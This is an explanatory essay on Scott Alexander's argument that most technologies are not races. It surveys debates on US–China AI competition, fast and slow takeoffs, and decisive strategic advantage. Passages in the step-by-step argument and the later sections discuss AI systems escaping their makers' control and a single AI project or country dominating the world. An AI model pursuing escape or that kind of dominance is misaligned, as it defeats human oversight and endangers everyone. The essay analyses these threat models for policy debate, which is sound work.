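# Scott Alexander's argument that most technologies aren't races

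## What the post argues

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* is an essay about artificial intelligence and competition between countries. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, published it in April 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote it in response to the common objection that slowing AI down would let China "win" the "AI race". Alexander argues that this objection only works if a small lead in AI would have a decisive and lasting effect. If it would, he thinks people should worry more about losing control of AI altogether than about China.

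An AI race, in the sense that matters here, is a competition in which arriving first brings a large advantage that latecomers cannot easily undo. Companies and governments compete to be first with all sorts of things, but only competitions with such a lasting advantage count as races. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post asked how to distinguish a case where one country gets there first and others then catch up from one where the winner exploits its victory until the loser really wishes it had won. Alexander claims that the second case is rare.

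### The setting in spring 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. Its signatories included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Alexander was already arguing in public about AI risk with the economist Tyler Cowen, and he links to their exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. He published his post on races on 5 April, going by the date in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *National People's Congress* entry.

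Alexander was not enthusiastic about the letter. In a links post later that April, reprinted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *GPT-4* entry, he remarked that nobody had an argument for why a six-month pause would help. OpenAI, the developer most likely to train a bigger model in that time, had announced that it was not planning to. He wanted ten or twenty years of going slowly, with a lot of money for alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), and then going ahead. He also worried about a ban that never ended.

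The argument for delay is that alignment researchers need time. Alexander had put numbers on this in an essay on OpenAI's plans a few weeks before the post. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had once expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, around 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. That change would cut the time researchers had to learn to control such a system from about twenty years to about eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but on this view even a harmless chatbot does damage if it speeds up the whole field, because it leaves researchers less time.

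Less than a year earlier, Alexander had also written one of the better-known statements of the objection he was now attacking. *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August 2022 (audio version: Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), opens with an imagined world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. He thought AI was like that, because two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing the technology. If unaligned AI could end the world and nobody yet knew how to align it, perhaps safety people should treat those companies the way environmentalists treat Exxon.

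The biggest argument Alexander considered against slowing AI was China. American regulations do not bind China, whose government regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but conceded that solving alignment might be harder. The researcher Katja Grace, summarising the post in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, separated two worries that the word "race" tends to combine. One is whether whoever reaches superintelligence first is competent enough for the world to survive, and the other is whose values would shape the future if it does.

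Readers took the 2022 post as an argument against slowing AI, and Alexander objected twice. In September 2022, as quoted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* entry, he explained that he had meant to survey opinions, not defend one side. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI and added, "I'm not against it". So the April post is less of a reversal than it looks, though in it he argues against a consideration that he had earlier only reported.

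### The argument in steps

Alexander suspects that many people picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists without noticing what it implies. Transhumanists hope that technology will help people overcome their biological limits, and some were discussing superintelligent AI long before governments took an interest. Alexander says they had two reasons for talking about a race.

The first concerns whether developers care about alignment. If AI could destroy humanity once it passes some level of ability, someone has to align it before then, and it would be better for developers who care about alignment to reach that level before those who don't. Alexander accepts this reasoning but calls it academic for now, since in 2023 nobody knew how to align such a system. He adds in a footnote that he would prefer that everyone cooperated to implement a solution, with a race won by "the good guys"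 as his second choice.

The second reason concerns speed. Some transhumanists expect a singularity, a period in which AI compresses centuries or millennia of technical progress into a few years. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. In a fast takeoff (Alexander also says "hard takeoff"), this process takes AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks. If China were six months ahead of the United States, it might gain fusion power and starships overnight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead this large, which would let its holder dominate the rest of the world, a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander was "pretty skeptical" of such scenarios for AI as it then existed, because the bottleneck was so often compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from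 specialised chips, and a program cannot get more of them overnight by rewriting its own code.

With those two reasons on the table, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Either AI is an ordinary transformative technology, about as important as electricity, cars or computers, or it has a threshold beyond which a small lead becomes decisive.
2. If it is ordinary, rivals catch up, and coming second costs little.
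3. So if it is ordinary, the wish to beat China is a weak reason not to delay.
4. If it has such a threshold, the first system to cross it will probably escape its makers' control, whoever they are.
5. So if it has such a threshold, alignment matters more than who gets there first.
6. Either way, "we must beat China" does not by itself defeat the case for delay.

Premise 2 is a claim about history. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, economists' term for one that keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere. Alexander relies on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to their rivals, and through an economy or an army. He expects diffusion to erase most early leads, with rivals stealing the technology if necessary.

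Premise 4 is about engineering. When progress is gradual, developers can study a system at one level of ability and fix its faults before they build the next. In a fast takeoff, the system rewrites its own code many times in a night and jumps, in Alexander's phrase, "from level N to level N + 1,000,000", so nobody can debug the steps in between. As support, he notes that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. That is weak evidence, since it covers only his acquaintances, but the point about debugging doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks that alignment, once achieved, would survive the jump will still reject the premise. Alexander responds to that view, again in a footnote, by arguing that after an aligned singularity there would be so much of everything that it would hardly matter which of today's leaders had won.

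The step from 5 to 6 has a gap. Suppose the threshold is real and the United States delays alone. Then China eventually crosses it with an AI that is no better aligned, and the delay gains only as much time as the American lead. With the invented dates of 2022, stopping OpenAI would move superintelligence from 2040 to 2044, and stopping Facebook as well would move it to 2048. After that, nothing Americans do to their own companies would help. Those eight years could be very valuable to alignment researchers, so there is still a case for delay. But the prospect of China crossing the threshold anyway raises Grace's worry about competence, and Alexander's argument that the winner's identity matters little addresses the other worry, about values. His stated preference for cooperation is the natural reply to the worry about competence, but he mentions it only in a footnote.

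### Having it both ways

Alexander's central accusation is that many critics of delay "want to have it both ways". When someone raises alignment, these critics say that AI is just another technology and that such fears are science fiction. But when someone proposes waiting, they say a delay is unacceptable because America has to win. They assume that AI is like the car when they dismiss fears about alignment, but that it is unlike any earlier technology when they reject a delay.

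It helps to write down the comparison that both sides are making. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of losing control of AI, and $M$ the harm if that happens. Let $\Delta q$ be the amount by which the same delay raises the chance that China gets there first, and $C$ the harm if it does. Delay is then worth having, other costs aside, when

$$\Delta p \cdot M > \Delta q \cdot C.$$

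Alexander doesn't do this calculation, but each half of his argument is a claim about one of these terms. If AI is ordinary, $C$ is small. If a fast takeoff is coming, $M$ is the death of everyone and is much larger than $C$. He ends the post with this second comparison, saying that replacing one system of government with another isn't a big enough deal to trade off against "the chance we survive at all". Someone who thought a Chinese victory nearly as bad as extinction would reject that comparison, and for them the argument would fail even if the rest of it were sound.

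Critics accused of inconsistency may reply that they are merely uncertain, but any probability they give to a fast takeoff counts towards the danger of losing control as well as the danger of losing the race. If they give ordinary AI a probability of 80 percent and a fast takeoff 20 percent, for example, they can't cite the 20 percent as a reason to worry about the race and then ignore it when considering the loss of control.

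A better reply is to deny premise 1. A critic can consistently believe that AI will be much more important to armies and economies than the car ever was, that it will arrive without any sudden threshold, and that normal engineering will fix its faults. On that view, $C$ is large and $\Delta p$ is small. Alexander names nobody who argues in the inconsistent way, so readers can't tell from the post how many critics do and how many hold this more careful position.

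Alexander concedes that even an ordinary technology "might tip the balance of a badly timed war". This exception is larger than his brief mention of it suggests, since a government that fears war over Taiwan is worried about exactly that. He also says at the start that he is "not an AI policy person", that he expects specialists have gone into these questions more deeply, and that he will link to any rebuttals they write. Within days he linked to critics in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 271*, where he agreed that any technology with military uses is "more than zero a race". He still thought that under most assumptions AI was a race only in the way that stealth aircraft are.

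### Three cases

A slow takeoff falls between the ordinary technology of premise 2 and the fast takeoff of premise 4. In a slow takeoff, AI progress is rapid but continuous, and no single threshold separates having powerful AI from having none. The table lists what each case implies. Alexander doesn't explicitly state some of the entries, particularly in the middle row, but they follow from his argument.

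| Case | Coming second | Alignment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | Costs little, outside a badly timed war | A matter of routine engineering | Beating China is a weak objection, but there is also little safety reason to wait |
| Powerful but gradual AI (slow takeoff) | Leaves a country with worse AI, though not with none; the cost depends on how fast AI improves and spreads | Developers can test each system before the next, if competition leaves them time | Depends on how long it lasts, who joins in and what they do with the time |
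| Fast takeoff | May be permanent | Comes before everything else | Time for alignment is worth more than a lead, but a country acting alone gains only as much time as its lead allows |

Alexander gives the middle row the least space, only a few sentences. He mainly compares AI to the stealth bomber and observes that a country two years behind has "slightly worse AIs" rather than none. Whether "slightly" is right depends on how much AI improves in two years. A two-year lag means little when each model is a modest improvement on the last, but it could matter a great deal when models are doing much of the research.

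In an earlier passage, which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reprints, Alexander expected a slow takeoff to give people time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. He also expected the outcome to be muddled and hard to control, because it would come less from any one actor than from ordinary political and economic competition. Believers in the race have something close to this in mind, and most of the later dispute has been about slow takeoffs. Alexander returned to the subject in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he asks how much of the American lead particular safety rules would use up.

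## Did being first with electricity, cars and computers matter?

Alexander uses three historical examples to support premise 2 of his argument, that rivals catch up in an ordinary technology and lose little by coming second. For each, he asks who had the technology first, who got rich and who has it now.

Scott Alexander suggests in his Astral Codex Ten post that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity. Edison made a fortune, but his descendants don't rule the world, and Alexander doubts that electricity gave even the United States any special advantage. Cars have at least two possible winners, Karl Benz and Henry Ford, because many steps separated the first prototype from a widely used product. Both men got rich and their companies still matter, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much. For computers, Alexander lists five candidates, from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and notes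 that the world's chip manufacturing now centres on Taiwan. Every developed country has all three technologies. He says none of them changed the balance of power, except perhaps briefly in the Second World War, when British machines were breaking Germany's Enigma code.

These are odd questions to ask about the power of states. Edison's personal fortune has no bearing on whether American factories outproduced German ones. Asking who has electricity today means looking more than a century later, by which time a country could have fallen behind, lost a war because of it and still caught up.

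### Trucks and horses

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader called Erusian replied that electricity, cars and computers had all been races. Britain won the electricity race, and Austria and later Germany took decades to catch up. The United States won the car race, which humiliated Germany so much that Hitler claimed to have redeemed the country from the defeat. The Soviet Union gave up the computer race in the 1970s, when it stopped developing its own designs and decided to steal Western ones.

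Erusian agreed that such advantages run out. The American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s or 1970s, when other countries came to have decent cars too. But two world wars were fought in those years. By the second, the Americans had more trucks than horses, while the reverse was true of the Germans, though Erusian admitted this was a vast oversimplification. Germans today may be glad that their country lost, but Germans at the time were not. On this view, even a temporary lead matters if a war comes before it ends.

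Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch made a similar case in *AI Race*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They distinguish a definite race, which has a finishing line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite one, such as the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which neither side can safely be behind at any moment. Alexander remarks that nobody designs American car policy around beating China in the hope that research on family cars will improve tanks. Prasad and Welch point out in reply that the large American car industry did help the country to build tanks and planes in the Second World War, when American factories supplied two-thirds of the Allies' war needs.

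All this is good evidence that a big car industry helps in a long war, but weaker evidence that winning a race to develop the car helps. Several people in the Astral Codex Ten thread pressed Erusian on the difference. One cited the historian Adam Tooze, who in *The Wages of Destruction* attributes the German army's reliance on horses to weaker industry and a shortage of oil. Another pointed out that the British blockade kept Germany short of petrol, so trucks would have been hard to run even if the factories had built them. In the First World War, when armies moved mostly by horse, Germany had fewer horses than its enemies, partly because it couldn't spare the food. A third commenter thought that probably little would have changed if Germany had kept its early lead in car technology and reached some technical milestone before the United States, since car technology was easy to copy and the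 American economy was far stronger overall.

The history of the car mostly supports the view that being first didn't matter much. Germany had an early lead through Benz but lost it when Ford worked out how to make cars cheaply. Japan, which played no part in the early competition, later overtook the Americans. One reader observed that the leading car makers of each period have mostly come from the leading industrial powers of the time, and that the United States would probably have led in 1950 even if Ford had never lived.

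Erusian answered that Germany had tried hard to close the gap and failed. Hitler wanted a mechanised army, and the state put great effort into Volkswagen, but the company had little success until long after the war. Meanwhile, Ford's German subsidiary was among the country's most successful car makers. Erusian argued that German industry was weak partly because Germany had lost the earlier race. Taiwan is an example of the reverse, since it used its success in semiconductors to build up a relatively backward economy. By this point both sides agreed that production was what counted in the war, but they still disagreed about whether losing a technology race is a cause or a result of weak industry.

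### Electricity in armies and navies

An anonymous reader emailed Alexander a more systematic treatment of the same problem. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, then at DeepMind, studied how electricity affected armed forces between the mid-1800s and the end of the First World War. Economists usually define general-purpose technologies by their steady improvement, their wide use, and their dependence on changes in other technologies for their full benefits. For example, a factory that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work.

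The paper calls the military counterpart a "general-purpose military transformation" and predicts that it will be broad and slow and will work partly through industry.

Electricity improved many parts of warfare, giving armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing for guns. Contemporaries had instead expected it to win wars through some spectacular weapon, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine so deadly that it would bring peace to the world. Together, electrical range-finding and communications let a dreadnought, the new battleship that Britain and Germany were competing to build, fire its heavy guns as a single system. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could do this, according to Ding and Dafoe's 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*.

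Electricity also changed what factories could make. Electric motors accounted for slightly under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, according to the same draft. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. American industry built more than 250,000 in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity was only one cause of these increases. The draft cites a study of five countries that questions how much electrification raised productivity, as well as newer research that finds a general increase.

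The benefits of electricity took decades to arrive. Industry had its first dynamos in the 1870s, but Ding and Dafoe date the full effect on American manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Germany's air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

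A general-purpose technology has many more civilian uses than military ones, so most of the money and skill is outside the armed forces. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when civilians with the same skills could make about $100. The army had also wired its coastal defences for direct current, and eventually had to switch to the alternating current that commercial suppliers used. Ding and Dafoe therefore propose that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

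To test it, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. A Japanese delegation came to Russia in 1877 to learn from its experts on electric mines, and in 1904 Russian forces became the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat when they jammed Japanese radio. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. But the country had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people, and it bought essential components abroad until the First World War cut off the supply. Russian electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders because the Russians lacked the skill to encrypt their messages. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners.

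Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia's military would have struggled with any new technology, since Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects. Submarines entered service in the same period and also changed naval warfare, but they had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, the best of them equal to foreign boats, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, British submarines sank fifteen merchant ships during the war, and a single class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916–17.

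This is a sensible control, and it counts against the idea that Russian commanders simply disliked new technology. It does less to separate the effects of a weak electrical industry from those of a weak economy, because a poor country can often afford a small elite force of submariners long before it can wire its factories. The two technologies also weren't fully independent, since Ding and Dafoe note that Russia relied on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines. They also acknowledge that one case can't establish a general theory. The argument about German trucks remains partly unsettled for a similar reason, since countries with a weak car industry tend to be weak in other industries too.

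### Can rivals simply copy?

Ding and Dafoe were arguing against two other political scientists, who expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gap between countries. Daniel Drezner argues that these technologies spread from leaders to laggards faster than something like a space programme does, because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz applied a similar idea to AI in 2018. He wrote that if commercial firms lead development and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, advances will reach armed forces around the world sooner, first movers will find it harder to stay ahead, and the gap between the United States and China could narrow. He also considered reasons this might not happen, including that compute might be too expensive for all but the wealthiest countries.

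Alexander puts this view more bluntly when he says that a country that comes second "can just steal the tech and catch up". Ding and Dafoe object that an army needs more than one dynamo to electrify. It also needs electricians, suppliers and officers willing to change how they work, none of which it can steal.

Part of this disagreement is about what diffusion means. A technology can reach a rival country within a few years and then take decades to spread through that country's factories and regiments. Horowitz, Drezner and Alexander are mostly thinking of the first process, and Ding and Dafoe of the second. Russia had electricity in the first sense at Tannenberg, but it had not yet spread widely through the army. This is compatible with Alexander's observation that all developed countries have electricity now.

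That is a problem for premise 2, because laggards don't catch up automatically, and coming second can leave them much worse off in the meantime. But the same evidence also weakens the case for racing. The advantage went to countries that used electricity widely, came slowly, and depended little on where the inventions were made. A six-month pause in training new models looks trivial compared with a lag of about forty years, but Alexander actually wanted to go slowly for ten or twenty years, which looks significant unless companies and armies keep adopting the models they already have.

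AI's main military effects may arrive faster than electricity's did. Ding and Dafoe calculated that if AI took as long as electricity, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, those effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Their earlier draft mentions evidence that the delay has shortened with successive general-purpose technologies. AI might shorten it much further if it can do the work of the engineers who install it, which electricity could not.

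### From armies to great powers

Ding has since extended the argument from armies to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which he summarises in *Research*. He thinks countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, rather than by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries, as an older theory holds. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the older theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon. Ding thinks that spreading a technology widely depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best scientists.

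*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it mechanised many industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses gained more from computers because they used them more widely.

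Ding's book is about how technologies like these change the balance of power. If he is right, Alexander was wrong to say that they don't. Alexander was right, though, that the inventors' nationality mattered little. Electricity is a less clear case than it might seem, because Ding credits the American surge of the late nineteenth century to machine tools, and electric power had barely reached factories by then.

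Drezner, one of the reviewers, complained that the theory picks out general-purpose technologies only in retrospect. He added that, under the theory, shifts of power are set in motion decades before they occur, which leaves politicians little they can usefully do. Ding replied that researchers can now estimate from patents how general a technology is becoming, and that governments can at least avoid harmful steps such as shutting out Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. David Kang, another reviewer, thought Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, whatever it did with computers. Ding answered that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. Those figures make Japan a serious rival, but with about half America's population it would have needed about twice the output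 per person to become the larger economy, so its failure to do so is weak support for the theory.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a conclusion more favorable to the view that these technologies were races. In Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race*, he draws on the historian Paul Kennedy's idea that countries become great powers by mastering the most important technologies of their day. Kennedy's list includes electricity and the combustion engine, and Smith adds computers, which covers all three of Alexander's examples. Smith also suggests that leaders can fall behind when the important technologies change. The rise of industry made Dutch trade matter less, and Britain's early advantage in steam mattered less once other countries were ahead in aviation and combustion engines.

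However, a country can master a technology without being first, as the United States did with the car. A list of great powers and the technologies they mastered also has the same problem as the truck example, because a country with the strongest industry will tend to master whatever is important at the time. Smith's examples are stronger evidence that it is dangerous to neglect a major technology for a generation than that it is dangerous to adopt one a year or two late.

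One reader in the Astral Codex Ten thread thought the two sides were using different scales. Everything else looks small compared with a singularity, but to a government that doesn't expect one, the prospect that AI might make China's economy 40 percent larger looks enormous, and officials already know how to worry about that kind of change.

These critics led Alexander to concede that military technologies are "more than zero a race", though he did not say how much more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 271*, he credited the commenters Erusian, Tatu Ahponen and Jumpingjacksplash, as well as Ding and Dafoe. He kept his comparison with stealth aircraft, and argued that people could present AI as an existential threat only by assuming the stakes of a singularity without the singularity itself.

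## When would a lead in AI be decisive?

Alexander's comparison with stealth aircraft depends on a distinction between binary and graded technologies. When the United States invented the stealth bomber, its rivals had planes that were only slightly worse, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary explosives. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander writes that there is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys only half a city. He thinks only a fast takeoff would make AI binary.

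### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons also improved by degrees. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the first full-scale hydrogen device, tested by the United States in 1952, had the force of about 10 million tons. The earliest atomic bombs did damage comparable to the largest conventional air raids. In March 1945, American bombers burned down much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did, though the raid took about 300 aircraft instead of one.

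Alexander could reply that the first step was still abrupt. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and a country with half that amount has no bomb. If so, the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 should show what a lead in a binary technology is worth.

The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States less of an advantage than one might expect. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948, and its leaders weren't willing to start a war to keep their monopoly. The essayist Gwern writes in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that bombing Moscow first, as the mathematician John von Neumann suggested, could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but nobody was ever going to do it. Alexander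 says the brief monopoly was enough to win the Second World War. But Germany surrendered before the first test, and according to Gwern neither Germany nor Japan had a genuine rival project.

In Alexander's best example of a race, the winner had a four-year lead and then faced an armed rival for forty years. This supports his doubts about racing but weakens the distinction he uses to explain them. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how much the leader can build before others catch up, and on what it is willing to do in the meantime.

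### Thirty years in three

A graded technology could also produce a decisive lead if the gap grew wide enough. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) makes this argument for AI. Kokotajlo assumes a slow takeoff and adopts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could take over the world if it chose to.

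Alexander starts by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. No country took over the world, because no great power ever got thirty years ahead of the others.

If progress runs $s$ times faster, though, the lead a country needs shrinks in proportion:

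$$L = \frac{30}{s} \text{ years}$$

Thirty years of industrial-age progress would take three years at 10 times the speed, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at 100 times. Multiplying any lead by the speedup gives its length in industrial-age years.

| Lead | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
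| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

A three-month lead, about the gap some analysts found between the best American and Chinese models in late 2026, is not quite enough even at the highest speed. A six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

The thirty-year figure is a guess, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. These were mostly failures to control a country rather than to win battles, but Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough for "complete world domination", which would take both.

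Kokotajlo also uses a toy model to explain how a project could keep such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more discoveries than any single rival, even if its rivals together discover far more than it does. If it also works slightly faster, its lead grows. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but he argues that an AI project leaks much less than an entire economy.

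Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If AI then lets everyone gain 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

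It's easy to see from this what happens to his arithmetic. Let $H$ be the number of hoarded ideas and $r$ the rate at which the rival gained ideas before the speed-up. The lead in calendar time is now $H/(sr)$, and each year of it is worth $s$ industrial-age years, so the whole lead is worth

$$s \times \frac{H}{sr} = \frac{H}{r}.$$

The speed-up cancels out, so the lead in the example is worth three industrial-age years both before and after AI speeds everything up. Kokotajlo reaches much the same conclusion without the formula. He argues that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

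The result is different if every project shares nothing. Each one advances only on its own ideas, so a rival three years behind reaches each stage three years after the leader. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. If progress speeds up tenfold and the lead stays at three years, that lead is worth thirty years of progress at the industrial-age pace.

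So the argument depends on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major country, unlike a company, could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily.

### Outgrowing everyone else

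A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's economy.

Two countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. The essay illustrates this with the curve

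$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another. Once it is 90 percent of the way to the date at which the formula gives it infinite output, it is eleven times as large. Real growth would run into physical limits first, and the essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much at all.

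Trade makes a decisive lead harder to achieve. Countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon recover.

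Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by selling their services abroad. If their AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, Germany would have those robots.

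The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. In both the essay and Kokotajlo's corrected model, a lead becomes decisive when the leader keeps its discoveries to itself, and a government would have to decide to do this and then make its own companies comply.

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to be able to do the same, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". In its example, a company starts with a trillion dollars of machinery that copies itself every month. After nine months it has \$512 trillion worth, compared with about \$400 trillion in the rest of the world. The author would bet against machinery multiplying that fast as soon as AI reaches human level, but thinks it more plausible after a burst of AI self-improvement.

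### What would the winner do?

Some advocates of racing start from the premise that a lead in AI could be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does so in *The free world must prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that no country could make up for being behind in superintelligence.

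Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war lasting 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if self-improvement is rapid.

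Early stealth aircraft were part of the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, so the war is a fair reply to Alexander's choice of example. Enough incremental improvements can win a war outright. But Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles. Much of his case depends on this prediction, and his evidence is a list of technologies that nobody has built yet.

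Everyone Alexander knew in 2023 who believed in fast takeoffs was a "doomer", but Aschenbrenner believes in one and is not. He expects the takeoff to last months instead of a night, and he thinks people can keep control of it. He still takes alignment seriously, and wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can use part of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the takeoff. He says a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety.

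Aschenbrenner avoids the inconsistency that Alexander alleges in his opponents, since he counts a takeoff as a reason to fear both China and the AI. But the lead he wants only helps with safety if Americans give some of it up, and they would have to do so when they believe a few months could decide everything. He thinks the same fear would wreck a treaty with China, and it isn't clear why it would affect an American government any less.

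Kokotajlo has similar expectations but has drawn a very different conclusion. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan to delay superintelligence under which the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies scales up quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off joining. By 2026, Amodei was calling for frontier labs to slow down. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security. He argues that it would be a suicide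 race, because both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control.

Gwern asks what the United States would do if it won the AI race against China by a year. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China has its own systems. He challenges the race's supporters to say which of these they want and why they are sure the people in charge would go through with it.

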